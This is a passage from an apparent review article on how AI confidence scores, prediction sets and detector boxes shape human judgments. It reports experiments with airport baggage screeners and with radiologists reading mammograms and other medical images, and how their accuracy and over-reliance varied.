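High confidence scores raised trust by an estimated 0.10 points on the rating scale, which was not statistically significant, although the paper's abstract states that they increased trust substantially. The paper also reports that high scores reduced diagnostic accuracy by 1.5 percentage points and attributes this to over-reliance, but clinicians did not agree with the AI significantly more often when its scores were high. Oddly, the paper lists a much larger fall of 8.7 points with low scores as not significant. The two groups had similar margins of error on the other measures, so one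 of the two accuracy figures may be a misprint.

The design also makes cause and effect hard to separate. The AI's scores came from the images, so harder images probably got lower scores, and those images would slow clinicians down even if they ignored the score. Everyone also saw the displays in the same order, with unscored diagnoses before scored ones. Rezaeian and colleagues therefore offer some evidence that clinicians become more careful when a score is low, but little evidence about whether the scores help them reach the right diagnosis.

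### Listing the plausible labels

A prediction set replaces the single label and score with a list of labels that could plausibly be right. Instead of "knife, 0.58" for an umbrella rib, the operator might see "knife or umbrella". A longer list suggests that the image is harder for the system to label.

The usual method is conformal prediction, and Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, explain its most common form. A developer takes n labelled images that the model did not train on and calculates 1 minus the score that the model gave to the correct label of each. A large value means that the model gave the truth a low score. The developer then chooses an acceptable error rate, α, and sorts the values from smallest to largest. The cut-off q is the value in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new image, the set contains every label that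 satisfies

1 − score(label) ≤ q.

With 99 images and an error rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest value. If this is 0.85, every label with a score of at least 0.15 goes into the set. If the model scores an object at 0.58 for "knife", 0.30 for "umbrella" and 0.07 for "scissors", the set is "knife or umbrella". If it scores another object at 0.97 for "bottle", the set is just "bottle".

The method works because a new image from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. Its value therefore has at least a 90% chance of falling within the lowest 90, and whenever it does, the correct label is in the set. This holds no matter how poor the model's original scores are, although a poor model will produce large sets.

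The 90% is an average over many images, so sets for clear images might contain the correct label 98% of the time and sets for cluttered ones only 70%. The guarantee also fails if the new images differ from those used to set the cut-off, as they would in fog or at an airport with different luggage. Hullman and colleagues add that a set doesn't show which of its labels is most likely. People can weigh a calibrated probability directly against the harm a mistake would do, but the set "knife or umbrella" looks the same whether the chance of a knife is 80% or 20%.

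Prediction sets can still help people more than fixed lists do. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) compared giving people no help, the model's three highest-ranked labels, or a prediction set as likely as those three to contain the correct label. They used one visual task and two text tasks, with 50 people in each group. In the visual task, participants had 0.22 seconds to view a photograph of a common object taken from an awkward angle, then chose one of 20 labels. The prediction sets in this task averaged 1.7 labels.

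People were more accurate with prediction sets than with three-label lists in all three tasks. In the visual task, accuracy with prediction sets was about half a standard deviation higher than with the lists and 0.8 standard deviations higher than with no help. The sets helped most when they held a single label. A weaker image model produced fewer single-label sets and a smaller benefit. But for objects that the model recognised poorly, such as batteries and blankets, people with prediction sets tended to do worse than people with no help. The sets did not make people consistently faster.

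Results were more mixed with longer lists and degraded images. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues assigned 600 people to one of four conditions: no help, the model's top label with its score, its top ten labels with their scores, or a prediction set without scores. Each person labelled 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 labels. Twelve of the photographs had heavy artificial blur, snow or frost.

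Overall, people were right 41% of the time without help, 63% with the top label, 64% with the top ten labels and 66% with prediction sets, but accuracy varied widely between images. On corrupted images that were still easy for the model, people did best with the top label (90%), followed by the top ten (86%) and prediction sets (80%). The table shows the results for corrupted images that were hard for the model.

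| Display | Accuracy when sets averaged 30 labels | Display contained the truth | Accuracy when sets averaged 91 labels | Display contained the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 24% | – | 52% | – |
| Top label | 17% | 0% | 41% | 10% |
| Top ten labels | 36% | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| Prediction set | 45% | 90% | 51% | 90% |

The right-hand half of the table is good evidence of over-reliance. People who saw ten mostly wrong suggestions got 30% right, while those who saw the same images without suggestions got 52%. Each suggestion came with a score, but the scores were unreliable on these images. The prediction sets avoided this harm because they grew longer and usually still contained the correct label, but a list of 91 labels was no better than no list. The sets kept their 90% coverage partly because of the images chosen. The researchers report that coverage on corrupted images was more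 typically around 80%.

Shorter lists may help mainly because they leave fewer wrong answers to choose from. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) tested this with 2,751 people, 1,200 images and 16 possible labels. Except on very easy images, people chose correctly more often when the set was smaller, as long as it contained the correct label. They also did better overall when they had to choose from the set than when they could pick a label outside it. People alone were right 76% of the time and the model 85%, so many of the choices the restriction prevented were probably mistakes.

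Such a restriction would be hard to defend at a checkpoint, because a screener who plainly saw a real pistol couldn't report it if the set were "hairdryer or drill". *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) proposes a way for designers to cap the average rate of such failures, in which a person fails with the system but would have succeeded alone. Using data from two human studies, it also finds that reducing these failures sacrifices some overall accuracy.

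### Many boxes and little time

None of these experiments used a detector that draws several boxes on one image. Participants received exactly one recommendation for every case. A detector also doesn't show candidates that score below its threshold, and these may be the ones for which the operator's judgment is most valuable. Scores can therefore help people reject false alarms far more directly than they can help them catch misses.

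When an image has several boxes, the operator also has several probabilities to combine. If an image has six boxes, each with a calibrated score of 0.9, and the errors are independent, the chance that all six are right is 0.9⁶, or 53%. An operator who sees six high scores at a glance could easily overlook that at least one box is wrong in nearly half of such images. Low-scoring boxes also compete for attention, so an operator who might check one carefully might not do the same for ten.

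Most participants had plenty of time. Those in the 1,000-label experiment spent about 75 seconds on each of 16 images, and Cresswell and colleagues set no time limit for answering, although the photograph disappeared almost at once. A screener with a queue waiting might read only the highest number or ignore the numbers. The income, city and puzzle experiments also asked people to answer before they saw the AI's answer, so they had their own judgment to compare with it. Screeners lack that advantage if the boxes appear with the X-ray.

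Screeners would also find it harder to learn on the job how reliable the scores are. Participants in the income task found out after every trial whether they and the AI had been right. Screeners at a checkpoint get much less feedback, since they may learn what was in the bags they searched but rarely what was in those they cleared. Their situation is closer to that of the people who judged city photographs without feedback, only about a quarter of whom noticed that the scores were off by ten points.

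The harm from inflated scores seems the most likely of these results to apply to object detectors. High confidence made wrong advice more persuasive for both photographs and puzzles, and nothing suggests that bounding boxes would prevent this. The benefit of accurate scores is less certain, because it depends on whether operators can do better than the detector on the boxes it scores low. Trained screeners and radiologists may well do better, but the ultrasound study, the only one here with professionals, did not show this.

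Prediction sets might suit security detectors because these have only a few classes, which would keep the lists of possible labels short. A list such as "knife or umbrella" could remind a screener that the box may be a false alarm. For boxes with nothing dangerous in them, the possible labels would need to include harmless objects or plain background. Even then, a 90% guarantee would apply only to the labels of the boxes drawn, so the detector could still miss any number of knives.

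## How do boxes change what people find and miss in a visual search?

When a detector misses a knife, the operator can find it only by searching the image themselves. Boxes elsewhere in the image influence where the operator looks during that search and when they stop. A box on a harmless object is a miscue if the real target is somewhere else in the image. Experiments with luggage, mammograms and letter displays have mostly shown that correct boxes help people find the targets they mark, and that miscues can make people miss a target elsewhere. The size of both effects depends on how often targets appear and how often the boxes are right.

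### From the first glance to the decision to stop

People see fine detail only near the point they are looking at, so they search an image in a series of brief pauses, or fixations. They tend to look early at a bright red outline, partly because anything that stands out strongly from its surroundings can draw the eyes automatically, which psychologists call attention capture. They also look there deliberately, because a marked area is more likely than the rest of the image to contain a target.

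The operator then judges the marked object. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Some cues are more equal than others*, suggest that a false frame may be easier to dismiss around a pair of socks than around a pen, which looks like a knife from some angles. An operator who decides that the object is a weapon usually stops searching. Stopping does little harm at a checkpoint, because someone then opens the bag and may find anything else in it.

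The greater danger comes when the operator rightly decides that the marked object is harmless. Nobody has time to inspect every part of an image closely, so people stop searching when they judge that looking further is not worthwhile. An operator who has just checked a box may stop sooner (psychologists call this early quitting), either because the box seemed to be the only suspicious place or because checking it took up much of the available time.

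Researchers who track eye movements divide misses into search errors, where the person never looked directly at the target, and recognition errors, where the person looked at it but took it for something harmless. Quitting a search early leads to search errors.

### Why people miss rare targets

People also tend to quit early when they seldom find anything. *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) describes a well-known experiment in which people looked for tools among overlapping objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but up to 30% when only 1% did, a pattern called the low-prevalence effect.

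People miss rare targets more often than common ones for several reasons. Eye tracking shows that most of these misses happen because people stop searching before their eyes reach the target. People also demand stronger evidence before they report a rare target, while their sensitivity (d′) stays about the same. Some misses happen because people press the "no target" key out of habit, but the effect remains when they can correct their answers.

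When targets are rare, most alarms are false, so operators may also start to ignore alarms, including correct ones. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. It adds to the low-prevalence effect, since both make operators more inclined to say no target is present.

### Boxes on mammograms

Kunar and colleagues tested how boxes and rare targets interact by pasting pictures of breast masses into real mammograms. Each experiment had 24 participants, all members of the public with brief training. In the first two experiments, everyone looked for one particular cancer. One group never saw boxes, while the other saw a red box around 60% of the cancers, a box elsewhere in the image for 20%, and no box for 20%. Some cancer-free images also had a box. The researchers told participants that the box would probably mark the cancer if there was one, but that it could be wrong or missing.

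| | Cancers missed when 50% of images had one | Cancers missed when 2% of images had one |
|---|---|---|
| Box on the cancer | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Box elsewhere | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| No box on this image | 1.7% | 25.8% |
| Group that never saw boxes | 0.7% | 10.2% |

When cancers were rare, people missed the most in images without a box. They missed 25.8% of these cancers, significantly more than the 10.2% missed by people who never saw boxes. Kunar and colleagues attribute this to over-reliance. A stronger low-prevalence effect may also have contributed, because people had even less reason to expect a cancer in an image without a box than in the set as a whole. Only 20 of the 3,750 images without a box, or about 0.5%, contained a cancer. A more sensitive detector would leave even fewer targets among the unmarked images.

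Across all the rare cancers, people with boxes missed about 11.5%, so the boxes did not reduce misses overall. However, the group with boxes judged 5,000 images in this condition, compared with 1,000 for the group without, so tiredness or boredom may have affected the group with boxes more.

Later experiments used four kinds of cancerous mass and four kinds of benign mass, and participants had to report any mass they saw. When cancers appeared in 2% of images, participants without boxes missed 20% of the cancers. Another group, with boxes, missed 3% when the box was on the cancer, 24% when it was elsewhere and 16% when there was no box. Across all cancers, that averages about 10%, so this time the group with boxes had about half the miss rate of the group without them.

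But the group with boxes also reported a mass in about 36% of the images that had none, compared with 13% for the group without boxes. Sensitivity, or how well people told images with a mass from images without one, was about 1.6 with boxes and 2.0 without when calculated from these averages. This suggests that the boxes made people readier to report a mass but no better at telling the images apart. The comparison is rough, because false alarms varied widely between groups. In a condition where half of the images had a mass, a box on a mass-free image made a false alarm more likely in two groups, but their rates were very different. One group gave false alarms on 46% of mass-free images with a box and 27% of those without, while the rates were 11% and 7% in another group, which did only this condition.

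Boxes also affected how people classified the masses they found. In the first of these groups, people correctly called a cancer cancerous 74% of the time when the image had no box, but only 60% of the time when it had a box elsewhere. They may have assumed that anything dangerous would have a box.

Participants usually answered within one or two seconds, and no patient depended on their answers. The results are therefore better evidence of how boxes influence a quick search than of how often trained radiologists would make the same mistakes.

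### Why a reliable box can be more harmful when it is wrong

An online experiment from 2024 tested whether people adjust their search to the quality of the boxes. The 163 participants looked for a letter T among Ls on a noisy background, and a third of the images contained a T. One group saw no marks. Two other groups saw a red circle around one letter in every image with a T and in half of the images without one. In the images with a T, the circle marked the T 75% of the time for one of these groups and 25% of the time for the other.

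| | No circles | Circle right 75% of the time | Circle right 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found overall | 63% | 78% | 67% |
| Targets found when the circle was elsewhere | – | 42% | 62% |
| Average search time when a circle was present but no target | – | 3.3 s | 4.5 s |

The more reliable circles helped overall, but people who had them missed more than half of the targets that the circle did not mark. People with the less reliable circles did about as well on images with unmarked targets as people with no circles.

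Stopping early was partly a sensible response to the odds. Once a participant had ruled out the circled letter, the chance that a T was elsewhere in the image was 20% with the reliable circles and 43% with the unreliable ones, so participants had less reason to keep searching when the circles were reliable. By the same logic, the better a detector is, the less reason its operator has to search the rest of the image, and the more likely they are to overlook its rare mistakes.

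People with the reliable circles finished faster even on images without one, taking 3.5 seconds compared with 4.4 for people who never saw circles. A circle on a harmless letter shortened their search by only another quarter of a second, so most of the time saving did not depend on seeing a circle. They seem to have adopted a quicker way of searching in general.

Similar misses occurred in an earlier experiment with X-ray images of bags, by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan (2005). Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) summarise its findings in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*. Students searched greyscale images for knives, with marks showing where a knife might be. The marks helped, especially when they were usually right, but the students missed most of the knives when the mark was in the wrong place.

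In the dissertation *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task*, Goh (2005) compared a green circle around the suspicious object with a green border around the whole image. People relied on the circle more appropriately, benefited more when it became more reliable, and spent longer looking at the target. In a second session without the aids, people who had used one did better than people who had worked without an aid throughout, and those who had used the more reliable circle gained most. Correct marks may therefore help people learn what targets look like, at least in the short term.

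### Searching with a real detector

In *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search*, Deza, Surana and Eckstein used boxes from a trained detector, whereas researchers in the experiments above decided where to place the wrong boxes. Their 120 participants looked for people holding weapons in computer-generated outdoor scenes. Each scene contained 20 people, at most three of them armed. Participants did two 20-minute sessions, with boxes in one, both or neither. Red boxes marked people the detector had classified as armed, and blue boxes marked those it had classified as unarmed. The software hid detections that scored below 0.8.

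The researchers focused on the scenes with the smallest figures, and divided participants by whether they had found more or fewer targets than the detector in their first session. Boxes reduced false alarms in both groups. Among participants who had found more targets than the detector, sensitivity averaged 2.84 without boxes and 3.13 with them. Among those who had found fewer, it averaged 2.42 without boxes and 2.62 with them. But sensitivity did not differ significantly between participants who had boxes in the second session and those who did not.

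The detector alone had a sensitivity of 2.78, so the weaker searchers would have done slightly better by copying its answers than they did by combining them with their own. Their low scores partly reflect how the researchers formed the groups, but that does not explain why they scored below the detector even though they could see its answers. They also spent less time on each image when they had boxes.

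Eye tracking showed that people with boxes had usually looked at a target by their third fixation, yet they made about as many search errors as before. This may be because the boxes quickly led them to the targets the detector had recognised but did not help with the others. A blue box around an armed person could be worse than no box, since it marks the person as harmless. The weaker searchers made somewhat fewer recognition errors with boxes, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

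### Airport screeners and frames for explosives

Airports already use scanners that draw a red frame around possible explosives. The *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023), from the Center for Adaptive Security Research and Applications (CASRA) in Zurich, explains that these scanners recognise materials, while newer AI systems also recognise prohibited items by their shape. An explosives scanner can therefore mark a harmless object but not a knife in the same bag, because it is not designed to detect knives.

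Huegli and colleagues tested how such miscues affect professionals. They recruited 112 certified screeners at an international airport and analysed the results of 99, excluding those with unusually low detection rates or incomplete data. Each screener had up to 15 seconds to judge each of 534 colour X-ray images of cabin bags, of which 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. The simulated scanner marked 75% of the bombs and put a false frame on 7% of the other images. Three groups saw the same number of false frames, but in different places.

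| Group | Frames on bombs | Frames on harmless bags | Miscues on bags with a gun | Miscues on bags with a knife |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 48 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Miscues only | 48 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Both | 48 | 16 | 8 | 8 |

Before the test, the researchers told the screeners how often the scanner was right, warned them that a frame could be a miscue, and had them practise on 66 images with feedback. Even so, the two groups with miscues missed more knives than the group without them, by about 8 percentage points. The effect on guns, which are easier to spot, was weaker and less consistent. Compared with the group with false alarms only, the group with both kinds of error found fewer guns, but the group with miscues only did not differ significantly.

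The 8-point difference covers all the knives, including those in bags without a frame. In the group with miscues only, half of the knife images had a frame in the wrong place. If these images account for the whole difference, a miscue raised the chance of missing the knife by about 16 points.

It is harder to explain why the group with both kinds of error did no better, although it saw half as many miscues. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners who saw only miscues could learn that a wrong frame meant a weapon was elsewhere in the bag. In the mixed group, a wrong frame might equally mean that the bag was harmless. Differences in ability between the groups may also have contributed. All three groups saw frames, so the experiment cannot show whether screeners would have found more knives without them.

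Screeners found 90% to 93% of the bombs regardless of the kind of error. The kind of error did not significantly affect their false alarms or response times. Their stated trust in the scanner did not differ either, averaging about 3 on a seven-point scale in every group.

These results do not fit well with complacency, meaning that screeners stopped checking the scanner's output. Screeners followed correct frames much more often than wrong ones. They also found at least 90% of the bombs when the scanner marked only 75%, so on average they must have found at least 60% of the unmarked ones. Huegli and colleagues add that screeners could hardly become complacent when only 48 of the scanner's 80 frames were right. Frames can apparently draw attention away from a knife even if the screener doubts them. But the researchers did not track eye movements, so they could not tell whether screeners never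 looked at the missed knives or looked at them without recognising them.

Prohibited items appeared in 24% of the experiment's images. They are far rarer in airport screening, where artificial threats and covert tests raise their share to about 2–4%. Huegli and colleagues expect miscues to do more harm when targets are rarer, and the mammogram experiment with a single kind of cancer gives this some support.

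But miscues would also be rarer at an airport. A scanner that wrongly marks 7% of bags, whether or not they contain a knife, would produce a miscue for about 7% of knives. In the group that saw only miscues, half of the knives came with one. If each miscue raised the chance of missing a knife by 16 percentage points, airport screeners would miss about one extra knife in 100. The effect of each miscue could well be larger at an airport, but the 8-point difference is not an estimate of how many more knives screeners there would miss.

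### When screeners ignore correct frames

Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, found a much stronger cry-wolf effect with bombs that were harder to see. They tested 100 professional screeners on bombs, guns and knives hidden inside electronic devices such as laptops. A simulated scanner drew frames around suspected bombs. It marked 12 of 16 bombs but also framed 34 harmless images, so only about a quarter of its frames were right. One group saw the devices in trays without frames, another in trays with frames, and a third inside packed bags with frames.

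| | Devices in trays | Devices inside bags |
|---|---|---|
| Correct frames that screeners ignored | 42% | 54% |
| Unmarked bombs that screeners missed | 60% | 82% |
| Bombs found overall, marked or not | About 54% | About 39% |

The scanner alone marked 75% of the bombs, so the screeners dismissed many more correct frames than they found unmarked bombs. Frames helped screeners find more bombs in trays than the group without frames did, but also nearly doubled the false-alarm rate. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger recommend a hand search of every bag the scanner marks, which would stop screeners from dismissing correct frames.

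They interpret the misses of unmarked bombs as over-reliance on the absence of a frame. Their evidence for this is weaker, because the bombs were hard to find anyway. Even screeners without frames missed more than 46% of the bombs in trays, so a 60% miss rate for unmarked bombs may not be much worse. For devices inside bags, the study had no comparison group without frames. Trust ratings did not significantly predict how often screeners followed the frames or accepted their absence.

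Screeners did much better in the 2025 experiment, where 60% of the frames were right and the bombs were not inside electronic devices. Either difference could explain the improvement. An earlier study by the same group, summarised in CASRA's newsletter (2021), examined how compliance depends on the scanner's reliability and on screeners' unaided ability. Huegli and colleagues (2022) report that screeners in that study followed frames less often when the targets were difficult. With easy targets, screeners could judge for themselves whether a frame was right, which weakened the cry-wolf effect. Operators who most need a box's help may therefore also find it hardest to tell when to accept it.

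### Frames for guns and knives

Airports are beginning to use systems that mark guns and knives as well as explosives. *Frankfurt Airport deploys APIDS software at checkpoints* (Bielby, 2026) reports that the airport is introducing software that detects prohibited items in carry-on bags, and that security staff make the final decision. CASRA has run an eye-tracking experiment on how such systems change screeners' attention and search, including how long they look at threats with and without the marks, but had not published the results by July 2026.

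Frames around knives could have different effects from frames around explosives. A system that marks most knives would leave fewer for screeners to find unaided, and a frame on the knife itself would draw their attention to it. But screeners who learned that the system usually marks knives might search unmarked bags less carefully, much as people in the mammogram experiment missed more cancers when no box appeared.

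## What do boxes and region scores do to doctors reading medical images?

Many doctors now read images on which an AI has marked suspicious regions with a box, circle or outline, often with a score. They have years of training that the lay observers in the mammogram experiments above lacked, which might help them judge the marks and search the rest of the image. In most of the studies in this section, correct marks helped doctors find more abnormalities, but wrong or missing marks still misled many of them.

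From here on, "sensitivity" has its usual medical meaning of hit rate, such as the share of cancers that a reader finds, rather than the d′ measure used earlier. "Specificity" is the share of healthy cases that the reader judges healthy.

### Finding more with an accurate AI

Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, reports an eye-tracking experiment first published in 2025. Twelve Dutch radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. They read them first without help and then, at least 52 days later, with a commercial system called Transpara. Its screen opened with a risk category for the whole examination. Radiologists could then click to see circles around suspicious soft tissue and diamonds around calcium deposits, each with a score from 1 to 100. These scores are not probabilities of cancer, as the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane reminds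 trainees in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*

The radiologists rated how suspicious each mammogram looked and decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. With AI support, the area under the curve (AUC) for their ratings rose from 0.93 to 0.97. The AUC is the chance that a radiologist rates a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without, so guessing would give 0.5. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but neither change was statistically significant.

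With AI support, the radiologists looked at less of the breast (9.5% of its area, down from 11.1%) and spent longer looking at the cancers (5.4 seconds, up from 4.4). They did not look at the cancers any sooner, perhaps because they began with their usual search and then clicked to see the marks. Average reading time hardly changed, but they spent 5 seconds less on examinations in the low-risk category and 10 seconds more on those in the medium-high category.

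Across all 12 radiologists, missed cancers fell from 165 to 115 out of 900 readings. Gommers calls a miss a recognition error if the radiologist looked at the cancer for a second or less, and a decision error if they looked for longer. Based on the published percentages, search errors fell from about 21 to 10, recognition errors from about 50 to 24, and decision errors from about 94 to 81. The marks may therefore have helped mainly with cancers that radiologists would otherwise have barely looked at, although the mix of error types did not change significantly.

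Everyone read the images without AI first, so familiarity could explain some of the changes. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), a small study that used the opposite order, suggests that this is a real concern. Three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes and then, at least two weeks later, without them. When a box correctly marked a lump in the lung, they took 4.9 seconds longer and looked at 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs than without boxes. The researchers suggest that the effect of marks differs between kinds of image. But in both experiments radiologists looked at less of the image in the second session, which used AI in one experiment and not in the other.

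Marks can help even when most of them are wrong. A capsule endoscope is a camera that a patient swallows to record hours of video of the small bowel. In *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, Miyazono, Umeno and colleagues (2026) tested a YOLO-type detector that draws boxes with confidence scores on the video. They set its threshold at only 0.1 so that it would miss few lesions. Two experienced endoscopists each read about half of 249 examinations with boxes and the other half without.

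| | Without boxes | With boxes |
|---|---|---|
| All lesions found | 86.4% | 98.8% |
| Small clusters of widened blood vessels found | 60.9% | 96.7% |
| Average reading time | 17.9 min | 13.7 min |

The detector drew an average of 1,470 boxes per video, and 63% of them did not mark a confirmed lesion. The endoscopists rejected nearly all of these false boxes. Airport screeners did much worse when about three-quarters of the boxes they saw were false, ignoring around half of the correct ones. One reason for the difference may be that 86% of the patients had at least one lesion, so the boxes were worth checking. The same lesion also appeared in many video frames. Each confirmed lesion had about 86 boxes on average, which gave the endoscopist many chances to notice it.

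However, the endoscopists using boxes recorded no lesions that the detector had failed to mark, although they reviewed the whole video. They missed 18 lesions that their colleague found without boxes. The real detection rates are probably lower than reported, because the list of true lesions came from the two endoscopists' own readings, with a third settling disagreements, and so leaves out any lesion that both missed.

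### When the AI misses a cancer

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, chose many images on which the AI was wrong. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and read them again six weeks later with Lunit, a commercial system. The software outlined any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100.

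| What the AI did | Images | Readers without AI | Readers with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 14 | Found 71% | Found 39% |
| Marked a cancer-free image | 14 | Correctly passed 21% | Correctly passed 39% |

The set also included 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly and 6 cancer-free images that it left unmarked. The percentages in the table are medians across the readers.

The fall from 71% to 39% is strong evidence that readers relied too much on the absence of a mark, because the same people had found many of these cancers without AI. A reader at the median would have missed four or five more of the 14 cancers with AI. The cause is somewhat uncertain because everyone used the AI in the second session, but familiarity with the images would not normally make cancers harder to find.

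More surprisingly, readers did better on the AI's false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the AI drew two outlines scored at 35 and one scored at 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI. The low scores may have reassured readers that a doubtful area was harmless. Readers could also have been less willing to recall women in general during the second session, which would explain why they both missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. The median recall rate fell from 71% to 39% for cancers the AI missed and from 79% to 61% for images it falsely marked.

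The eye-tracking results do not settle why readers' sensitivity fell. On cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second, down from 0.47. On its false alarms, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds on average, down from 0.56. The researchers, quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), say that readers' eye movements changed only when the AI was wrong. Pesapane concludes that the eye-tracking data explain the missed cancers. But a drop of 0.03 fixations per second means one fewer fixation about every 33 seconds, which seems too small a change to explain a 32-point fall in sensitivity. Readers may have looked at some of these cancers and dismissed them because the AI had not marked them.

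AuntMinnie also reports that the median reading time rose from 25 seconds on images without outlines to 34 seconds on images with four or more. Taib and colleagues advise manufacturers to make their systems miss fewer cancers without adding marks. Lowering the threshold adds marks, so a manufacturer would need a detector that is better at telling cancers from healthy tissue.

### Why the mix of cases matters

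The AI was right far more often in one of the two mammography experiments than in the other, which may explain why their results seem to disagree. In the Dutch experiment, the AI alone had an AUC of 0.99. It did not put any of the 75 cancers in its lowest risk category or any cancer-free image in its highest. Radiologists who relied on it therefore seldom went wrong. In the British experiment, the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers and marked 14 of 20 cancer-free images.

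Even in the Dutch experiment, an intermediate score may have led radiologists to dismiss a cancer. One woman had a poorly defined mass that the AI put in the intermediate category. Eight of the 12 radiologists recalled her without AI, but only four did with it. Another woman's cancer fell in the AI's highest category, and the number of radiologists who found it rose from four without AI to nine with it.

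Gommers tested the effect of AI errors more directly in a second experiment. Nine radiologists read 150 mammograms, half with cancer and with more AI errors than usual. They read each mammogram three times, in sessions at least 18 days apart and in varying order. In one session they had no AI, in another they saw all the AI's marks immediately, and in the third they saw a risk category first and could ask for the marks.

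In the table, "AI wrong" means that the AI scored a cancer below 43, the minimum for a mark, or scored a cancer-free image 43 or higher. The published percentages imply that it missed 9 of the 75 cancers and marked 39 of the 75 cancer-free images.

| | No AI | Marks on request | Marks shown at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, AI right (102 images) | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| AUC, AI wrong (48 images) | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
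| AUC, all images | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Sensitivity, cancers the AI marked | 79.6% | 83.8% | 80.8% |
| Sensitivity, cancers the AI missed | 27.2% | 19.8% | 12.3% |
| Sensitivity, all cancers | 73.3% | 76.1% | 72.6% |

The same radiologists rated images more accurately with AI when it was right and less accurately when it was wrong. Both effects were statistically significant for AUC, and they were almost the same whether the marks appeared immediately or on request. This supports the idea that the mix of cases explains much of the difference between the Dutch and British results.

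The radiologists' AUC without AI was 0.38, which is worse than guessing, evidently because many of the 48 images misled them in the same way as the AI. The images combined cancers that looked harmless to the AI with healthy breasts that looked suspicious to it. Without AI, the radiologists found 27% of the cancers the AI missed, so their sensitivity had less room to fall than that of the British readers, who had found 71%. The falls in sensitivity on these nine cancers were not statistically significant.

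### How much benefit would outweigh the extra misses?

Marks increase the total number of cancers found if the gain on marked cancers outweighs the loss on unmarked ones. If the AI marks a share m of all cancers, the break-even point is

gain needed = loss on unmarked cancers × (1 − m) / m.

Suppose the AI marks 900 of 1,000 cancers, and readers' sensitivity on the other 100 falls by 32 percentage points, as it did in the experiment by Taib and colleagues. Readers then miss 32 more of the unmarked cancers. To make up for this, they must find 32 more of the 900 marked ones, a gain of about 3.6 percentage points.

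| Share of cancers the AI marks | Gain needed to offset a 32-point loss |
|---|---|
| 65% (as in the British test set) | 17.2 points |
| 80% | 8.0 points |
| 90% | 3.6 points |
| 95% | 1.7 points |

A gain of 3.6 points seems achievable. In the first Dutch experiment, radiologists gained 5.6 points across all cancers, none of which the AI had rated as low risk. The second Dutch experiment found little net change. When marks appeared on request, a gain of 4.2 points on 66 marked cancers outweighed a loss of 7.4 points on 9 unmarked ones. When marks appeared at once, the gain was only 1.2 points and the loss was 14.9, so radiologists found slightly fewer cancers overall. These differences could be due to chance, but they show how a large loss on a few cancers can cancel a small gain on many.

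A more sensitive AI lowers the gain that readers need on the cancers it marks, but it may also lead them to miss a larger share of unmarked cancers. In the letter-search experiment described earlier, people missed more unmarked targets when the circles were more reliable. At worst, the British readers would find none of the unmarked cancers, a loss of 71 points. If the AI marked 90% of cancers, they would then need to gain 7.9 points on the marked ones to make up for that loss. The calculation leaves out false alarms and treats all cancers as equally serious. If the AI tended to miss the most aggressive ones, finding more cancers in total might not benefit patients.

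The low-prevalence effect may make the loss larger in practice. Two-thirds of the mammograms in the British test set showed cancer, while Dutch screening finds cancer in about 7 women per 1,000. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe puts prevalence in North American screening at about 4 per 1,000 (quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, 2025).

The best evidence on the overall effect comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Sánchez (2026) summarises its results in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000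 women, compared with 1.76).

The benefits in that trial outweighed any harm from over-reliance. But the AI also helped decide whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of the marks. It also cannot show how many unmarked cancers the radiologists would have found if they had read the same images without AI.

### Experience helps, but not always

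Inexperienced doctors have the most to gain from marks, and the studies suggest that false marks also mislead them most. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, or bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 scans. Each radiologist read every scan with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. The AI highlighted the suspected aneurysm itself instead of drawing a box around it. Half the scans had at least one false mark.

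| | Less than a year in neuroradiology | Board-certified radiologists | Board-certified neuroradiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aneurysms found without AI | 69% | 97% | 94% |
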